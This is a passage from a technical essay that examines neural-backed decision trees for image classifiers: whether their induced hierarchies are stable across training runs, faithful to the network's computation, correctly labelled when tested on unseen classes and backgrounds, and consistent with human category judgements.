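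In a ResNet-50, the match improved with depth and was best near the end of the network. In a VGG-16, it was best at the first of the last three layers. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network during training, moved VGG's best layer earlier but did not improve the best score. A vision transformer scored lower than the ResNet. As in the experiments by Yang and colleagues, narrow classes were easier to recover when the broad categories combined unrelated things.

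Earlier work cited in *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) found that collapse is weaker in intermediate layers, but this does not necessarily make those layers a better source for a hierarchy. Malashin and colleagues found that the lower layers of their ResNet-50 matched WordNet less well than the top layers throughout training. *HOLE* (2025) reports a similar pattern for a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, where layer 11 had nine or ten clear clusters in each of ten samples of test images, while the number in layer 9 was higher and varied more.

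These results suggest that the last layer, which an NBDT always uses, is a reasonable choice for a ResNet. They also mean that two induced trees may differ partly because of the architecture, which is a problem when comparing a ResNet10 with a WideResNet.

### Would a second training run give the same tree?

The ten test samples in *HOLE* all went through the same trained network, so comparing them doesn't measure the effect of retraining. In *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) trained ten copies of a small network on CIFAR-10, changing only the random starting weights. All ten reached between 84.4% and 85.9% accuracy.

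They then gave every copy the same 1,000 test images, measured the distances between the images' feature vectors, and compared these distances across copies. In the final layer, the distances between single images shared only 44% of their variance across copies. The distances between class averages shared 88%, or 95% when measured as straight-line distance instead of with a measure based on correlation. The copies thus arranged the ten classes in much the same way but arranged the images within each class differently.

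Nguyen and Kornblith found that the grouping of individual images also varies between training runs. Three runs of the same network recovered the narrow classes about equally well, but in most layers they grouped different images together. The runs agreed more in the last layers when the broad categories combined unrelated classes.

The result on class averages is more relevant to a tree of classes, and it is encouraging. At full collapse, class weight vectors point in the same directions as these averages, so the weights may be similarly stable. But Mehrer and colleagues measured features in networks far less accurate than those Wan and colleagues used. A stable arrangement of classes also doesn't guarantee a stable tree. In the earlier example of four vectors at 0, 20, 39 and 60 degrees, the root separates the last class from the other three. If the third vector moves from 39 to 41 degrees,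 its nearest neighbour becomes the one at 60, and Ward linkage splits the classes into two pairs. The distances before and after this move share 99% of their variance, yet the trees differ at the root.

None of these studies repeats the NBDT's own clustering across several training runs, though doing so would take little compute. One could train ten ResNet18s on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights, cluster each last layer, and count how often each group appears. Only one in 17 of all possible binary trees over ten classes pairs cat directly with dog, so if nearly all ten networks made that pair, it would be a stable result of training this kind of network on these images. A group that appeared in only one or two of the trees, as the one with frog, cat and airplane might, would more likely be an accident of a single run.

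## Does the network itself decide by way of the tree?

Even if every training run produced the same hierarchy, the network might not use it to classify images. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) wrote in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* that a tree extracted from another model "mirrors the computation" of that model as long as it approximates the model well. If that were right, agreement between the tree's predictions and the model's would be enough to establish faithfulness. For the retrained NBDT, there is a better argument that doesn't depend on agreement.

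### The case for yes

An NBDT computes its answer from its branch probabilities, so changing them can change the answer. For the picture of a cat with logits 5 for cat, 1 for dog, 4.2 for car and 3.8 for truck, the tree gives vehicles 73.1% at the root and returns car. If a person overrules the root and sends the picture to the animal branch, the tree returns cat, which has 98.2% of the probability within that branch. Editing a saliency map or a TREPAN tree doesn't change the network's answer, because the network doesn't use either one to compute it. Wan and colleagues are referring to this ability to intervene in an NBDT when they write that people can verify or challenge each intermediate decision separately.

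The argument is strongest for hard inference, where the path fully explains how the tree gets from the node scores to a class, and nodes off the path play no part. Retraining strengthens the argument because the tree supervision loss adjusts the whole backbone to produce the right branch choices, so the groups have influenced the weights of every layer.

### What the path leaves out

The tree's decision path starts from the backbone's output, so it doesn't explain how the network turned pixels into evidence for a cat. That happens in the layers before the last one, which hold all but about 5,000 of the roughly 11 million weights in a ResNet18 for CIFAR-10.

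*Neural net / decision tree hybrids*, a proposal to use such trees for AI safety posted on the forum LessWrong in 2021 or later, concedes this point. In it, a machine learning engineer considers a future model with 300 trillion parameters and guesses that people will soon be able to understand about 500,000. The engineer likes the NBDT because companies are unlikely to build an expensive model with an unproven method, but might accept a tool for inspecting one they already have. The engineer admits that a large black box remains, since "you've only broken apart the last layer", and proposes arranging the whole network as a tree of modules, each small enough for people to inspect. The post also underrates the problem that, with many classes, the NBDT needs retraining to be accurate, so a company would end up inspecting a different model from the one it had.

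The path also misleadingly suggests a sequence of steps, because the last layer of an NBDT computes every logit before the first split. The software could work out the nine decisions of a CIFAR-10 tree in any order and get the same result. By contrast, *Explainable Adversarial Attacks on Coarse-to-Fine Classifiers* (2025) describes a classifier that does work in stages, where a coarse classifier picks a broad label that determines which fine classifier comes next.

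Evidence for cat even affects the choice between animals and vehicles, because the animals' score is the average of the logits for cat and dog. In the example, the average is 3.0 for animals and 4.0 for vehicles. Increasing cat's logit from 5 to 7.5 raises the animals' average to 4.25 and reverses the choice at the root. A reader who sees "animal" followed by "cat" would probably assume that the model first recognised an animal and then identified which one.

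Soft inference makes the displayed path even less complete. Wan and colleagues partly base their interpretability studies on the property that "one path is selected", which is true of hard inference. But their best accuracies come from soft inference, where the software compares all the leaves and then shows only the path to the one it chooses.

The choice between soft and hard inference affects some answers, not only their explanations. For a retrained ResNet18 on TinyImageNet, Wan and colleagues report in their appendix 63.77% accuracy with soft inference and 61.60% with hard inference. If both figures come from the same network, the two methods must disagree on at least 2.17% of the images. Whenever they disagree, the path displayed for the soft-inference answer includes at least one branch that was less probable than its sibling.

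Explaining why one class beat another can take only part of the tree, because the steps their paths share cancel when we compare their probabilities. The split between cat and dog is enough to explain why cat beat dog. Explaining why cat beat car takes the root and both lower splits, and explaining why cat beat every other class takes the whole tree.

### Which model does the path explain?

Retraining leaves three models that are easy to confuse: the original network, the retrained network used without its tree, and the NBDT. Only the NBDT uses the tree to compute its answer. *Wrapper Boxes* (2023) makes the same distinction for a related method, which places simple classifiers on top of a network's features. The method's explanations are faithful to the simple classifier that gave the answer, "*not* the original neural model", even though both use the same features.

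The NBDT and the retrained network without its tree have the same logits, but their accuracies differ by 2.3 points for a ResNet18 on TinyImageNet, so they disagree on at least 2.3% of the images. Wan and colleagues trained the ResNet18 again from scratch, so the original network has different weights from both. On CIFAR-100, the original network and its own induced tree disagree on at least 14% of images before retraining. On those images, the network cannot have reached its answer through this tree with averaged scores, though it might still use the same groups in some other way.

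Finding the groups in the retrained network would not settle that, since the retraining may have put them there. For example, *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) took AlexNet, trained on ImageNet's usual 1,000 classes, and used the main directions of variation in its features to define four broad classes. It then trained a similar network on only those four labels. The four classes were present in the original network, but they overlapped and were "not what organizes it". In the new network they occupied separate regions. The tree supervision loss is milder because it keeps the narrow labels, but it too could turn a faint grouping into an important one.

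### Why any tree can reproduce the network

Agreement with the original network can't show that it uses the tree's groups either, because a suitable choice of branch probabilities makes every tree agree perfectly. Let $P(j)$ be the sum of the network's probabilities for all the classes below node $j$, and give each child $j$ of node $i$ the probability

$$p(j \mid i) = \frac{P(j)}{P(i)}$$

This rule is the score built from sums of exponentials, written in terms of probabilities. Along a path, everything again cancels except the network's probability for the class at the end, however the tree groups the classes.

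For the picture with logits 5, 1, 4.2 and 3.8, the network gives cat 56.5%, dog 1.0%, car 25.4% and truck 17.0%. The table shows the results of applying the rule to a sensible tree and to one that pairs cat with truck.

| | Cat and dog against car and truck | Cat and truck against dog and car |
|---|---|---|
| Group containing cat | 57.6% | 73.6% |
| Cat within its group | 98.2% | 76.9% |
| **Cat overall** | **56.5%** | **56.5%** |
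| Group containing car | 42.4% | 26.4% |
| Car within its group | 59.9% | 96.1% |
| **Car overall** | **25.4%** | **25.4%** |

Both trees also give the network's exact probabilities for dog and truck. One tree would explain the answer as "animal, 57.6%; cat, 98.2%" and the other as "cat or truck, 73.6%; cat, 76.9%". Comparing the outputs, however precisely and on however many images, would give no reason to prefer the first explanation.

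This rule guarantees agreement for soft inference only. If the network gave cat 40%, dog 5%, car 30% and truck 25%, it would choose cat. Hard inference on the sensible tree would return car, because the vehicle branch would have 55% at the root. Hard inference on any tree matches the network if each node instead follows the branch containing the single most probable class.

An NBDT uses averages, which carry no such guarantee, so its agreement with the network measures how well the average logits of these groups lead to the network's answer. On a single picture, this measure can favour the wrong tree. With logits of 5 for cat, 1 for dog, 4.2 for car and 3.8 for truck, the network returns cat, but the sensible tree returns car. The other tree returns cat with a probability of 66.0%, because cat and truck average 4.4 against 2.6 for dog and car. Over many pictures the sensible tree would probably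 agree with the network more often, because similar classes tend to score well together, though under full neural collapse every tree would agree with the network on the training images.

### A close imitation can miss what matters

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found a further problem with agreement as a measure. Eshbaugh trained neural networks to predict numbers, fitted a linear model to imitate each network, and compared that model with a linear model fitted directly to the data. The score was $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

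On a data set of medical insurance costs, the imitation matched the network's outputs with an $R^2$ of 0.92 but lost the network's entire advantage over the linear model. It predicted the real costs with an $R^2$ of only 0.67, compared with 0.87 for the network and 0.78 for the linear model, which was trained without the network.

Good agreement with the network was also no guide to where the imitation would be accurate. In a test on California house prices, the imitation matched the network about equally well in the middle 80% of incomes and in the top 10%, with an $R^2$ of about 0.65 in both. Yet it predicted real prices much less accurately than the network in the middle 80% and more accurately in the top 10%.

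These were linear models of small networks, and Eshbaugh asked whether an imitation captures the structure of the data, not whether it describes the network's process. The lesson for an NBDT is that even a high agreement figure would need to be broken down by image difficulty. If the tree agreed with the original network on most images but differed on the hard ones, it would miss the cases people most want explained.

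### Broad groups in early layers

Evidence that the network decides from broad to narrow has to come from inside it, and some exists. In *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017) studied networks trained on ImageNet without information about how its classes are related. In more than 98% of the networks' mistakes, the predicted and correct classes were both natural objects or both artifacts. When they trained AlexNet, these two groups were visible in its mistakes after one epoch.

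To find where the separation happens, they trained a linear classifier on each layer's features and counted how often its answer fell in the right broad group. Early layers separated the broad groups nearly as well as the network's final output did, while narrow groups needed deeper layers. A few classes made of simple shapes, such as "ping-pong ball", were classified more accurately from features in the middle of GoogLeNet than at its output.

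This makes some kind of coarse-to-fine processing plausible, but it is weaker evidence for an induced tree. Alsallakh and colleagues took their groups from WordNet, not from clustered weights. Their linear classifiers show that a layer contains enough information to separate the groups, but later layers may not use it that way. The early information could also separate the groups without representing "animal" as a category. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) found that early layers of vision transformers mostly represent colours and textures, which could be enough to tell many animals from vehicles.

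Some features also did not follow the tree's groupings. Certain neurons that responded to wheeled vehicles also responded strongly to mammals, because they detected a pose that both share. A tree that separates animals from vehicles at the root has no node that corresponds to such a feature. No neuron clearly distinguished members of the group "devices" from other classes.

Alsallakh and colleagues then built the hierarchy into training. They added temporary outputs to AlexNet's layers, training the first layer to separate three broad groups and later layers to separate more. The share of images whose correct class was missing from the network's top five guesses fell from 19.6% to 13.0%, even though they removed the extra outputs after training. Like the NBDT's own retraining, this result shows that a network can benefit from a hierarchy. Part of the gain may come from giving early layers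 a training signal of their own, which they mention as an advantage.

*When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?* (2026) suggests that the order from broad to narrow is real but doesn't strictly follow a tree. It examined a model that generates CIFAR-10 images by removing noise step by step. Half of the images had settled on vehicle or animal by the time the noise level fell to 2.4, but half had settled on an exact class only at 1.1. However, "automobile" could be ruled out for an image while "truck" and "deer" were both still possible, which can't happen in a tree with a vehicle branch. A simple statistical model of each class's average image and pixel variation predicted most of this pattern, so the order may come largely from the image data. These results are only an analogy for a classifier, because the model generates images rather than classifying them.

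A network may not need the broad category to find the narrow one. *Visually Consistent Hierarchical Image Classification* (2024) tested whether CLIP, the network trained on pictures and captions, could pick the right broad and narrow categories for each image. CLIP often got the narrow one right and the broad one wrong. This may be partly because words like "equipment" don't fit any particular picture well, but it still shows that CLIP can get the narrow category right without getting the broad one right.

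### Changing the signal inside the network

A stronger test is to change the supposed cause and measure the effect. *H-Probes* (2026), a study of hierarchies inside language models, notes that a correlation between a hierarchical representation and success on a task does not establish that the model depends on that representation. The study therefore deleted the part of the model's internal signal that carried the hierarchy. On a set of mathematical word problems, this reduced accuracy more than deleting a random part of the same size did.

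Comparable tests exist for image models. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a layer's activity using a few active features out of 24,576. Changing the feature for a bird's beak shape or plumage colour changed the predicted species in the expected way. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) tested a broader category. Suppressing the 10% of units most selective for faces impaired face recognition, and activating such units biased the model towards perceiving faces whatever the input. These results make it credible that networks use internal signals for whole categories. But they concern one category or feature at a time, and none of the three studies tests an induced tree.

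Such a test has to alter the network's internal signal rather than the picture. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026), replacing the pixels showing sea and freight in pictures of ships did not change the network's answer, and across all the concepts tested, 96% of the altered images kept their correct label. The concepts remained in the features, apparently because the network inferred them from the rest of the scene. Erasing a concept directly from the features removed it completely.

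*Parasite Features* (2026) sets a strict standard for saying that a network carries out a given algorithm. A researcher runs the network on two inputs, takes the part of its internal state that supposedly holds one of the algorithm's intermediate results, and copies it from the first run into the second. For every pair of inputs, the second run must then end with the output that the algorithm would give if its intermediate result were replaced in the same way.

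Even this standard can be too easy to meet. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a theorem from Sutter and colleagues' *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), which shows that researchers can match a network to any suitable algorithm if they may use sufficiently complicated mappings between the network's internal state and the algorithm's variables. Summed probabilities have a similar problem, because enough freedom in the branch rule makes every tree fit. A useful test must therefore fix a simple mapping in advance.

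### An experiment on the tree

The last layer is the wrong place for the swap, because there every tree would pass. Let $m_A$ and $m_V$ be the average class weight vectors of the animals and the vehicles. Adding $t\,(m_V - m_A)$ to the feature vector, for some positive number $t$, changes the gap between the groups' scores by

$$t\,\langle m_V - m_A,\; m_V - m_A\rangle = t\,\lVert m_V - m_A\rVert^2$$

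This is positive for any two groups with different averages, including cat and truck versus dog and car. The test has to change a middle layer, where the network still has computation left to do. With CIFAR-10, the test could run as follows.

1. Train ten ordinary ResNet18s and build each network's induced hierarchy before testing anything. Use the networks whose root separates animals from vehicles.
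2. In a middle layer, use training images to find a few directions that separate the two groups. Fix their number and the method for finding them beforehand.
3. Run a test picture of a cat and one of a truck. Copy the truck's values along those directions into the cat's run, and let the later layers finish.
4. Record whether the answer becomes a vehicle. Repeat with a cat and a dog, where the swap should rarely change the answer because both are animals.
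5. Repeat everything with random directions, and with directions fitted to mixed groups of the same sizes.

If the swap usually changed the network's prediction from cat to a vehicle and the controls rarely did, the network would be using a shared signal for the broad category. That would support the root of the tree, but the other eight nodes would need their own tests.

A network with a shared vehicle signal could still score all the classes in parallel, since the signal could raise all four vehicle logits at once. To test whether the network chooses a group before a class, one could leave the vehicle signal in place and strengthen the evidence for cat. Enough cat evidence should change the prediction to cat if the network scores all the classes together, but no amount should if it has already chosen the vehicle group. Running the same tests on retrained networks would show how much of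 any dependence on the groups came from the tree supervision loss.

A failed swap would be hard to interpret. If the cat stayed a cat, the network might have no shared signal for vehicles, or the experimenters might have changed the wrong directions. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) could steer only 10–15% of the neurons and features they examined.

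## Do the splits mean what their labels say?

Anyone can check which pictures a node sends down its "animal" branch, but the label is only a hypothesis because it comes from the class names alone. The two groups at the root of the CIFAR-10 tree could be described as "animals and vehicles", "living things and manufactured things" or "things with eyes and things without". All three descriptions divide the ten classes the same way, so the training images can't show which one fits the node best.

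### The four-step test

Wan and colleagues test a label in four steps.

1. Propose a meaning for the node, such as animal against vehicle. WordNet can supply it, or a person can infer it from the classes on each side.
2. Collect images of classes that the network never saw in training but that the proposed meaning covers. An elephant is an animal, for example, and CIFAR-10 has no elephants.
3. Pass each image through the node and record which child it goes to.
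4. Calculate the share of images that went to the expected child. If it is low, propose another meaning and repeat the test.

The classes have to be new because the tree supervision loss has already trained the network to send horses to the "animal" side, whatever the node's label.

Step 4 allows several guesses at a node's meaning, so a wrong one may pass by luck. Suppose a node sends each of nine unseen classes left or right at random. Any one hypothesis has a 9% chance of matching at least seven of them, but someone who tries ten unrelated hypotheses has a 61% chance of finding one that does. Testing the best match on a fresh set of classes would fix this. The problem is smaller for "animal against vehicle" because that hypothesis came from WordNet before the test.

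The test also measures how many animals reach the "animal" branch, but not what else ends up there. A node with two branches has to send every picture down one of them, including pictures of chairs and mushrooms. If chairs went with the vehicles, "manufactured thing" might be a better label than "vehicle", but a test that uses only animals and vehicles wouldn't show this.

### Unseen animals and vehicles from CIFAR-100

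Wan and colleagues tested the root of a WideResNet28x10 tree, trained on CIFAR-10, on images of animals and vehicles from CIFAR-100. Between 80% and 95% of the images took the expected branch, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, so the root had learned something that applies beyond its ten training classes.

A split might only have learned to detect a resemblance to one of the classes the network was trained on. In Wan and colleagues' software examples, the tree classifies a zebra as a horse and a bear as a dog, though neither zebras nor bears were among the training classes. The bear gets 99.51% for animal, 99.35% for chordate, 99.69% for carnivore and 99.22% for dog. The dog label is wrong despite its high probability, so a high branch probability doesn't show that a picture belongs to any of the training classes.

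Resemblance to a single class probably doesn't explain the root's confidence, though. If the zebra image raised only the horse logit, by 10 points, the average of the six animal logits would rise by 1.67, giving the animal branch 84%. The software prints 99.31%, which requires the animal average to exceed the vehicle average by about 5 points. To produce that gap alone, the horse logit would have to be 30 points above all the others. More likely, several animal logits rose together or several vehicle logits fell together, as the tree supervision loss encourages. The retrained network therefore seems to respond to something the animal classes share, which isn't necessarily the animal itself.

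Wan and colleagues also searched ImageNet for the pictures whose feature vectors were most similar to an inner node's vector. The retrained network's matches included more pictures from classes missing from CIFAR-10 than an ordinary ResNet18's matches did. They conclude that the NBDT captures broad concepts such as "animal" better. They may be right, but a picture of an unseen animal can also score highly because of its surroundings.

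### Four nodes tested on TinyImageNet

A second experiment compared a tree with a plain network on images from TinyImageNet. Both used ResNet18 and were trained on CIFAR-10. A plain network has no inner nodes, so its answer counted as correct if the class it chose belonged to the right group. The last column shows how large the larger group would have to be for a model that always chose it to do at least as well as the tree.

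| Node | Classes tested | Tree | Plain network | Larger group needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal or vehicle | 71 | 74.79% | 66.08% | 54 |
| Placental or vertebrate | 36 | 54.89% | 45.50% | 20 |
| Carnivore or ungulate | 19 | 67.78% | 51.37% | 13 |
| Motor vehicle or craft | 9 | 77.78% | 69.33% | 7 |

The tree scores higher than the plain network at every node. Three of its four scores are well above 50%, but its score for "placental or vertebrate" is 54.89%. Those two labels overlap, as "chordate" and "ungulate" do, so "vertebrate" here can only mean vertebrates that aren't placentals.

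But 50% is the right baseline only if the two groups are equally large. Wan and colleagues report how many classes they tested at each node but not how many belong to each branch. The second node covers 36 animal classes and the last covers nine vehicle classes. If the root test included all of these, between 36 and 62 of its 71 classes were animals. With 54 or more, always answering "animal" would have been more accurate than the tree. The 19 carnivores and ungulates are all placentals, so if the second test included them and one other placental, such as an ape, always answering "placental" would have been more accurate there too. Separate accuracies for each branch would show whether the nodes do better than always giving the same answer.

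The smallest test also has only nine classes, which limits what it can show. TinyImageNet has 50 validation images per class, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for tiny-imagenet*. If the test used those, the last row is based on 450 images, and the tree's lead of 8.45 points amounts to 38 images, few enough that one class could account for the whole difference.

### Was the plain network a fair opponent?

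At the three lower nodes, the plain network could be marked wrong for choosing a class outside the node's two groups, which the tree could not do. For example, a picture of a bear might get logits of 4 for bird, 3.5 for dog, 2 for cat, and 1 each for deer and horse. The plain network predicts "bird", which counts as neither a carnivore nor an ungulate in this test, so it is marked wrong. The tree's node uses the same logits but compares only the average for cat and dog, 2.75, with the average for deer and horse, 1, so it chooses "carnivore" and is marked right.

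Random guessing therefore scores lower for the plain network than for the node. Only two of the network's ten classes are carnivores and two are ungulates, so guessing evenly among all ten would be right 20% of the time, compared with 50% for the node. The plain network achieves 39% of the possible improvement over guessing, and the tree achieves 36%. For the split between motor vehicle and craft, the figures are 62% and 56%. Real networks don't guess evenly, so these numbers don't show that the plain network is better, but they show how much of the tree's lead could come from the scoring. A fairer test would make the plain network choose only among cat, dog, deer and horse.

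The root comparison doesn't have this problem, because all ten CIFAR-10 classes are either animals or vehicles. The NBDT still leads there by 8.7 points, which is the best evidence in the table that it handles unseen classes better. It's unclear what produces that lead, because the two models differ both in how they were trained and in how they score a group. Testing each network with each scoring rule would separate the two effects.

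### Seashores and teddy bears

Images that fit neither label give a better idea of what a node responds to. Wan and colleagues ran TinyImageNet's seashore images through a CIFAR-10 tree, and 88% went to the vehicles with blue surroundings, mostly ship. They say the images contain no objects and conclude that the model relies on context, in this case water.

This is good evidence that water, or perhaps just the colour blue, counts towards "vehicle". It doesn't show how much that cue counts when the picture also contains an animal. The tree has no "neither" option, so even a weak cue can determine the result when nothing competes with it.

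Of the teddy bear images, 90% went to the animal side. Dog received the most, with 30% of all the images, twice an even share of the 90% among the six animals. Wan and colleagues attribute this to shared colour and texture, and regard the 90% as the model generalising to stuffed animals. Those images took the right branch if the label means "looks like an animal", but the wrong one if it means "animal", since a teddy bear is a toy. The tester has to decide which meaning is being tested before seeing the result.

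The teddy bears are also weak evidence that the network responds to the same likeness to animals that people see. Duyck, Costantino and colleagues (2024) report in *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain* that people readily see animal-shaped objects as animal-like, but deep networks usually do not represent them that way. Training networks on such objects produced this bias, but the other kinds of training they tried did not. The CIFAR-10 tree had an easier task, because its only alternative to "animal" was "vehicle", and a brown, furry toy doesn't look much like a vehicle.

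Even before any test, some groups in the CIFAR-100 tree, such as "cylindrical" and "blue background", suggest that splits can depend on cues other than the type of object. Wan and colleagues show a ResNet10 tree for ten TinyImageNet classes in which the root separates water animals from land animals. That split could depend on fins and legs, or on the water around the fish.

### How a node can pass the test on background alone

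A node could ignore objects and sort pictures by background, sending those with grass or trees to one side and those with sky, open water or road to the other. If 90% of the unseen animals have grass or trees behind them, and 90% of the unseen vehicles have sky, water or road, this node scores 90% in the four-step test. That is within the WideResNet tree's range of scores, so the score alone isn't enough to tell this node from one that detects animals.

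Psychologists face the same difficulty when they study people. *Perceiving animacy in ‘identical’ images* points out that animate and inanimate objects also differ in shape, curvature and texture, so it is hard to attribute an effect to animacy itself. It cites earlier work suggesting that differences in curvature explain why people find an animal faster among objects than among other animals.

A control would have to vary the object and the background separately. One could cut unseen animals and vehicles out of their photographs, paste each onto both kinds of background, and record how often the root chooses the animal branch. The table shows the expected results for a node that uses only the object, one that uses only the background, and an invented node that uses both.

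| Picture | Object only | Background only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal on animal background | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Animal on vehicle background | 100% | 0% | 65% |
| Vehicle on animal background | 0% | 100% | 30% |
| Vehicle on vehicle background | 0% | 0% | 5% |

The four-step test mostly uses pictures like those in the first and last rows, where all three nodes score at least 95%. The middle rows show how the nodes differ. For the node that uses both cues, changing the object shifts the result by 62.5 points on average and changing the background shifts it by 27.5, so "Animal" would be a fair but incomplete label.

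Cutting and pasting leaves rough edges that could affect the network, so the pictures in the first and last rows should also be pasted, using a background from another photograph of the same kind.

### What happens when researchers swap the backgrounds

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, ran a control of this kind on ordinary networks. They sorted part of ImageNet into nine groups based on WordNet: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. They pasted objects onto backgrounds from the same group or a random one. Accuracy was lower with random backgrounds than with same-group ones, by 6 to 14 points for networks trained on all of ImageNet and by 13 to 22 points for those trained on the nine groups.

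Even when more of the background covered the object, the networks trained on the nine groups were right 42% to 46% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the network answer with the background's group.

Training on broad groups slightly increased the reliance on backgrounds. Networks trained on nine groups lost 15.6 points from the swap, compared with 13.3 for networks trained on the 144 narrower classes inside those groups. The tree supervision loss also rewards broad distinctions, so it could increase this reliance a little, though an NBDT still trains on the narrow labels.

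There are two reasons to give the tree's labels more credit. More accurate networks tended to lose less accuracy when backgrounds were swapped, so a WideResNet may depend on backgrounds less than a ResNet18. Many of the mistakes that Xiao and colleagues counted also would not matter at the root of a CIFAR-10 tree, because a bird mistaken for a reptile is still classified as an animal.

An NBDT could be tested directly on their public test images. One set gives every object a background from the next group in the list. If the groups follow the order above, this set has birds on vehicle backgrounds and vehicles on reptile backgrounds, which are almost exactly the images required to test the root.

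People, like networks, rely on the background to recognise objects. *Depth in convolutional neural networks solves scene segmentation* tested people and seven networks with 6 to 152 layers, including a 10-layer and an 18-layer ResNet. Both people and networks recognised objects better on matching backgrounds than on mismatched ones.

The training images strongly affect how far a network relies on background. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, used Waterbirds, a dataset of water birds and land birds pasted onto pictures of water or land. The network makes a two-way choice, as a tree node does. A standard ResNet50 was right on 93.6% of the test images, but on only 74.9% in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. When they removed the few training images that showed birds on the wrong background, accuracy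 in the worst combination fell to 33.4%, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

Newer and much larger models have the same weakness. Qwen3-VL, a model that handles images and text, scored 86.5% overall but 70.6% in its worst combination, even with instructions to ignore the background.

An NBDT trained on CIFAR-10 is probably closer to the second Waterbirds experiment than to the first. Few photographs in the dataset show a ship on grass or a deer at sea, so training does little to make the root separate the object from its surroundings.

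## Do the splits follow human categories, and can they be made to?

A node can pass a test of its label and still split the classes in a way few people would choose, so we have to look at the groups themselves to judge whether they match human categories.

### Levels and overlaps in human categories

Psychologists usually describe categories at three levels. The same pet is a poodle at the subordinate level, a dog at the basic level and an animal at the superordinate level. In *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, Rosch and colleagues (1976) asked people to list the attributes of things. People listed few for "furniture", many more for "chair" and hardly any extra ones for "kitchen chair". They also tended to name pictures with the basic-level word. For living things, the basic level appeared to be "fish" and "tree", which is broader than the "trout" and "maple" the researchers had expected.

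Most CIFAR-10 classes, such as bird, dog and truck, are basic-level categories, so the inner nodes above them are all broader than the level at which people most easily say what the members have in common. ImageNet includes many dog breeds, so "dog" could be an inner node in its tree. But a binary tree has no such levels, and nothing in it marks a node with all the dogs as more natural than one that also includes wolves or one that leaves out three terriers.

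People group things by shape, setting and use as well as by kind. Wan and colleagues mention pencils and wires, which are cylindrical, and fish and boats, which are found in water. A bicycle and a helmet can be grouped because people use them together. Any two groups in a tree must either share no members or sit one inside the other, so most of these groupings can't appear in the same tree. Ten classes can form 1,012 groups of two to nine members, and a binary tree of those classes contains eight of them.

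Three simple choices show the conflict. Suppose a person sees three pictures at a time and picks the odd one out:

- From bird, airplane and cat, the person picks the cat, because the others fly.
- From bird, cat and truck, the person picks the truck, because the others are animals.
- From bird, airplane and truck, the person picks the bird, because the others are machines.

Each choice is reasonable, but no tree fits all three. Choosing cat requires bird and airplane to merge before cat joins them. Choosing truck requires cat to join bird before truck does. Truck would then join last, so the odd one out among bird, airplane and truck would be truck, not bird.

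### Is a bird more like an airplane or a cat?

Wan and colleagues argue against building the tree from WordNet, using birds as an example. WordNet groups birds with cats as animals, but Wan and colleagues consider birds visually closer to airplanes because both appear in the sky.

A tree that paired bird with airplane because both appear against the sky would be splitting on background rather than on how a bird looks. The example also doesn't fit the WideResNet's CIFAR-10 tree, which groups bird with the animals. Either the network represents birds and airplanes as less alike than the example suggests, or its weights reflect more than visual similarity.

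The example suggests that WordNet may be an imperfect stand-in for human judgement. WordNet sorts things only by kind, so a tree could depart from it and still group things as people would.

Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, found that a network's agreement with an official list of categories can be a poor guide to its agreement with people. They made 50,000 sets of three images from CIFAR-100, each with two images from one of its 20 superclasses and one from another. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy were generally better at finding the image from the other superclass, with a correlation of 0.70. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and how well networks matched people's own choices of the odd one out was only 0.099.

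The superclasses come from CIFAR-100, not WordNet, and some are arbitrary. For example, CIFAR-100 puts buses and trains in one vehicle superclass and streetcars and tractors in another. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat a tidy taxonomy as a record of how people judge similarity.

### Networks against human choices

The human choices came from THINGS, a collection of pictures of 1,854 kinds of object. Earlier researchers had shown 5,301 people sets of three pictures and gathered 1.46 million choices of the odd one out. People don't always agree, for example about a knife, a table and a candelabra. The researchers collected 25 answers for each of 1,000 sets and estimated that even a perfect predictor would match only 67.22% of individual choices, compared with a third for random guessing.

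A network does not output such a choice, so Muttenthaler and colleagues derived one from its feature vectors. They calculated the cosine between the vectors for each pair of pictures, picked the pair with the highest cosine, and counted the remaining picture as the odd one out. They then tried to match human choices more closely by learning a matrix that stretches and mixes the entries of each feature vector. They fitted the matrix to human choices about some objects and tested it on others. The table shows some of the results.

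| Network | Training images | ImageNet accuracy | Match with people | Match after the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 56.52% | 50.47% | 53.84% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 76.93% | 51.02% | 56.05% |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 78.56% | 50.86% | 55.95% |
| Vision transformer ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 81.07% | 42.02% | 47.89% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Captioned pictures | 83.90% | 46.71% | 60.64% |
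| ViT-G/14 | About 3 billion labelled images | 89.01% | 53.94% | 61.18% |

ResNet-50 is 20 points more accurate on ImageNet than AlexNet but matches people only about half a point more often. This is further evidence that more accurate networks don't have more sensible weights, at least if sensible means human-like. When the researchers held the training method fixed, a network's size and architecture made little difference to how often it matched people. The training images and the loss mattered much more.

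The gains from the matrix show that the features contain more human-like information than their raw distances reflect. CLIP improved by 14 points without any change to the network. The NBDT procedure clusters by raw distance, so it may miss relations between classes that the network has learned but that contribute little to the distances between its vectors.

Two other data sets gave similar results. In those experiments, 20 people arranged pictures on a screen so that similar ones lay close together.

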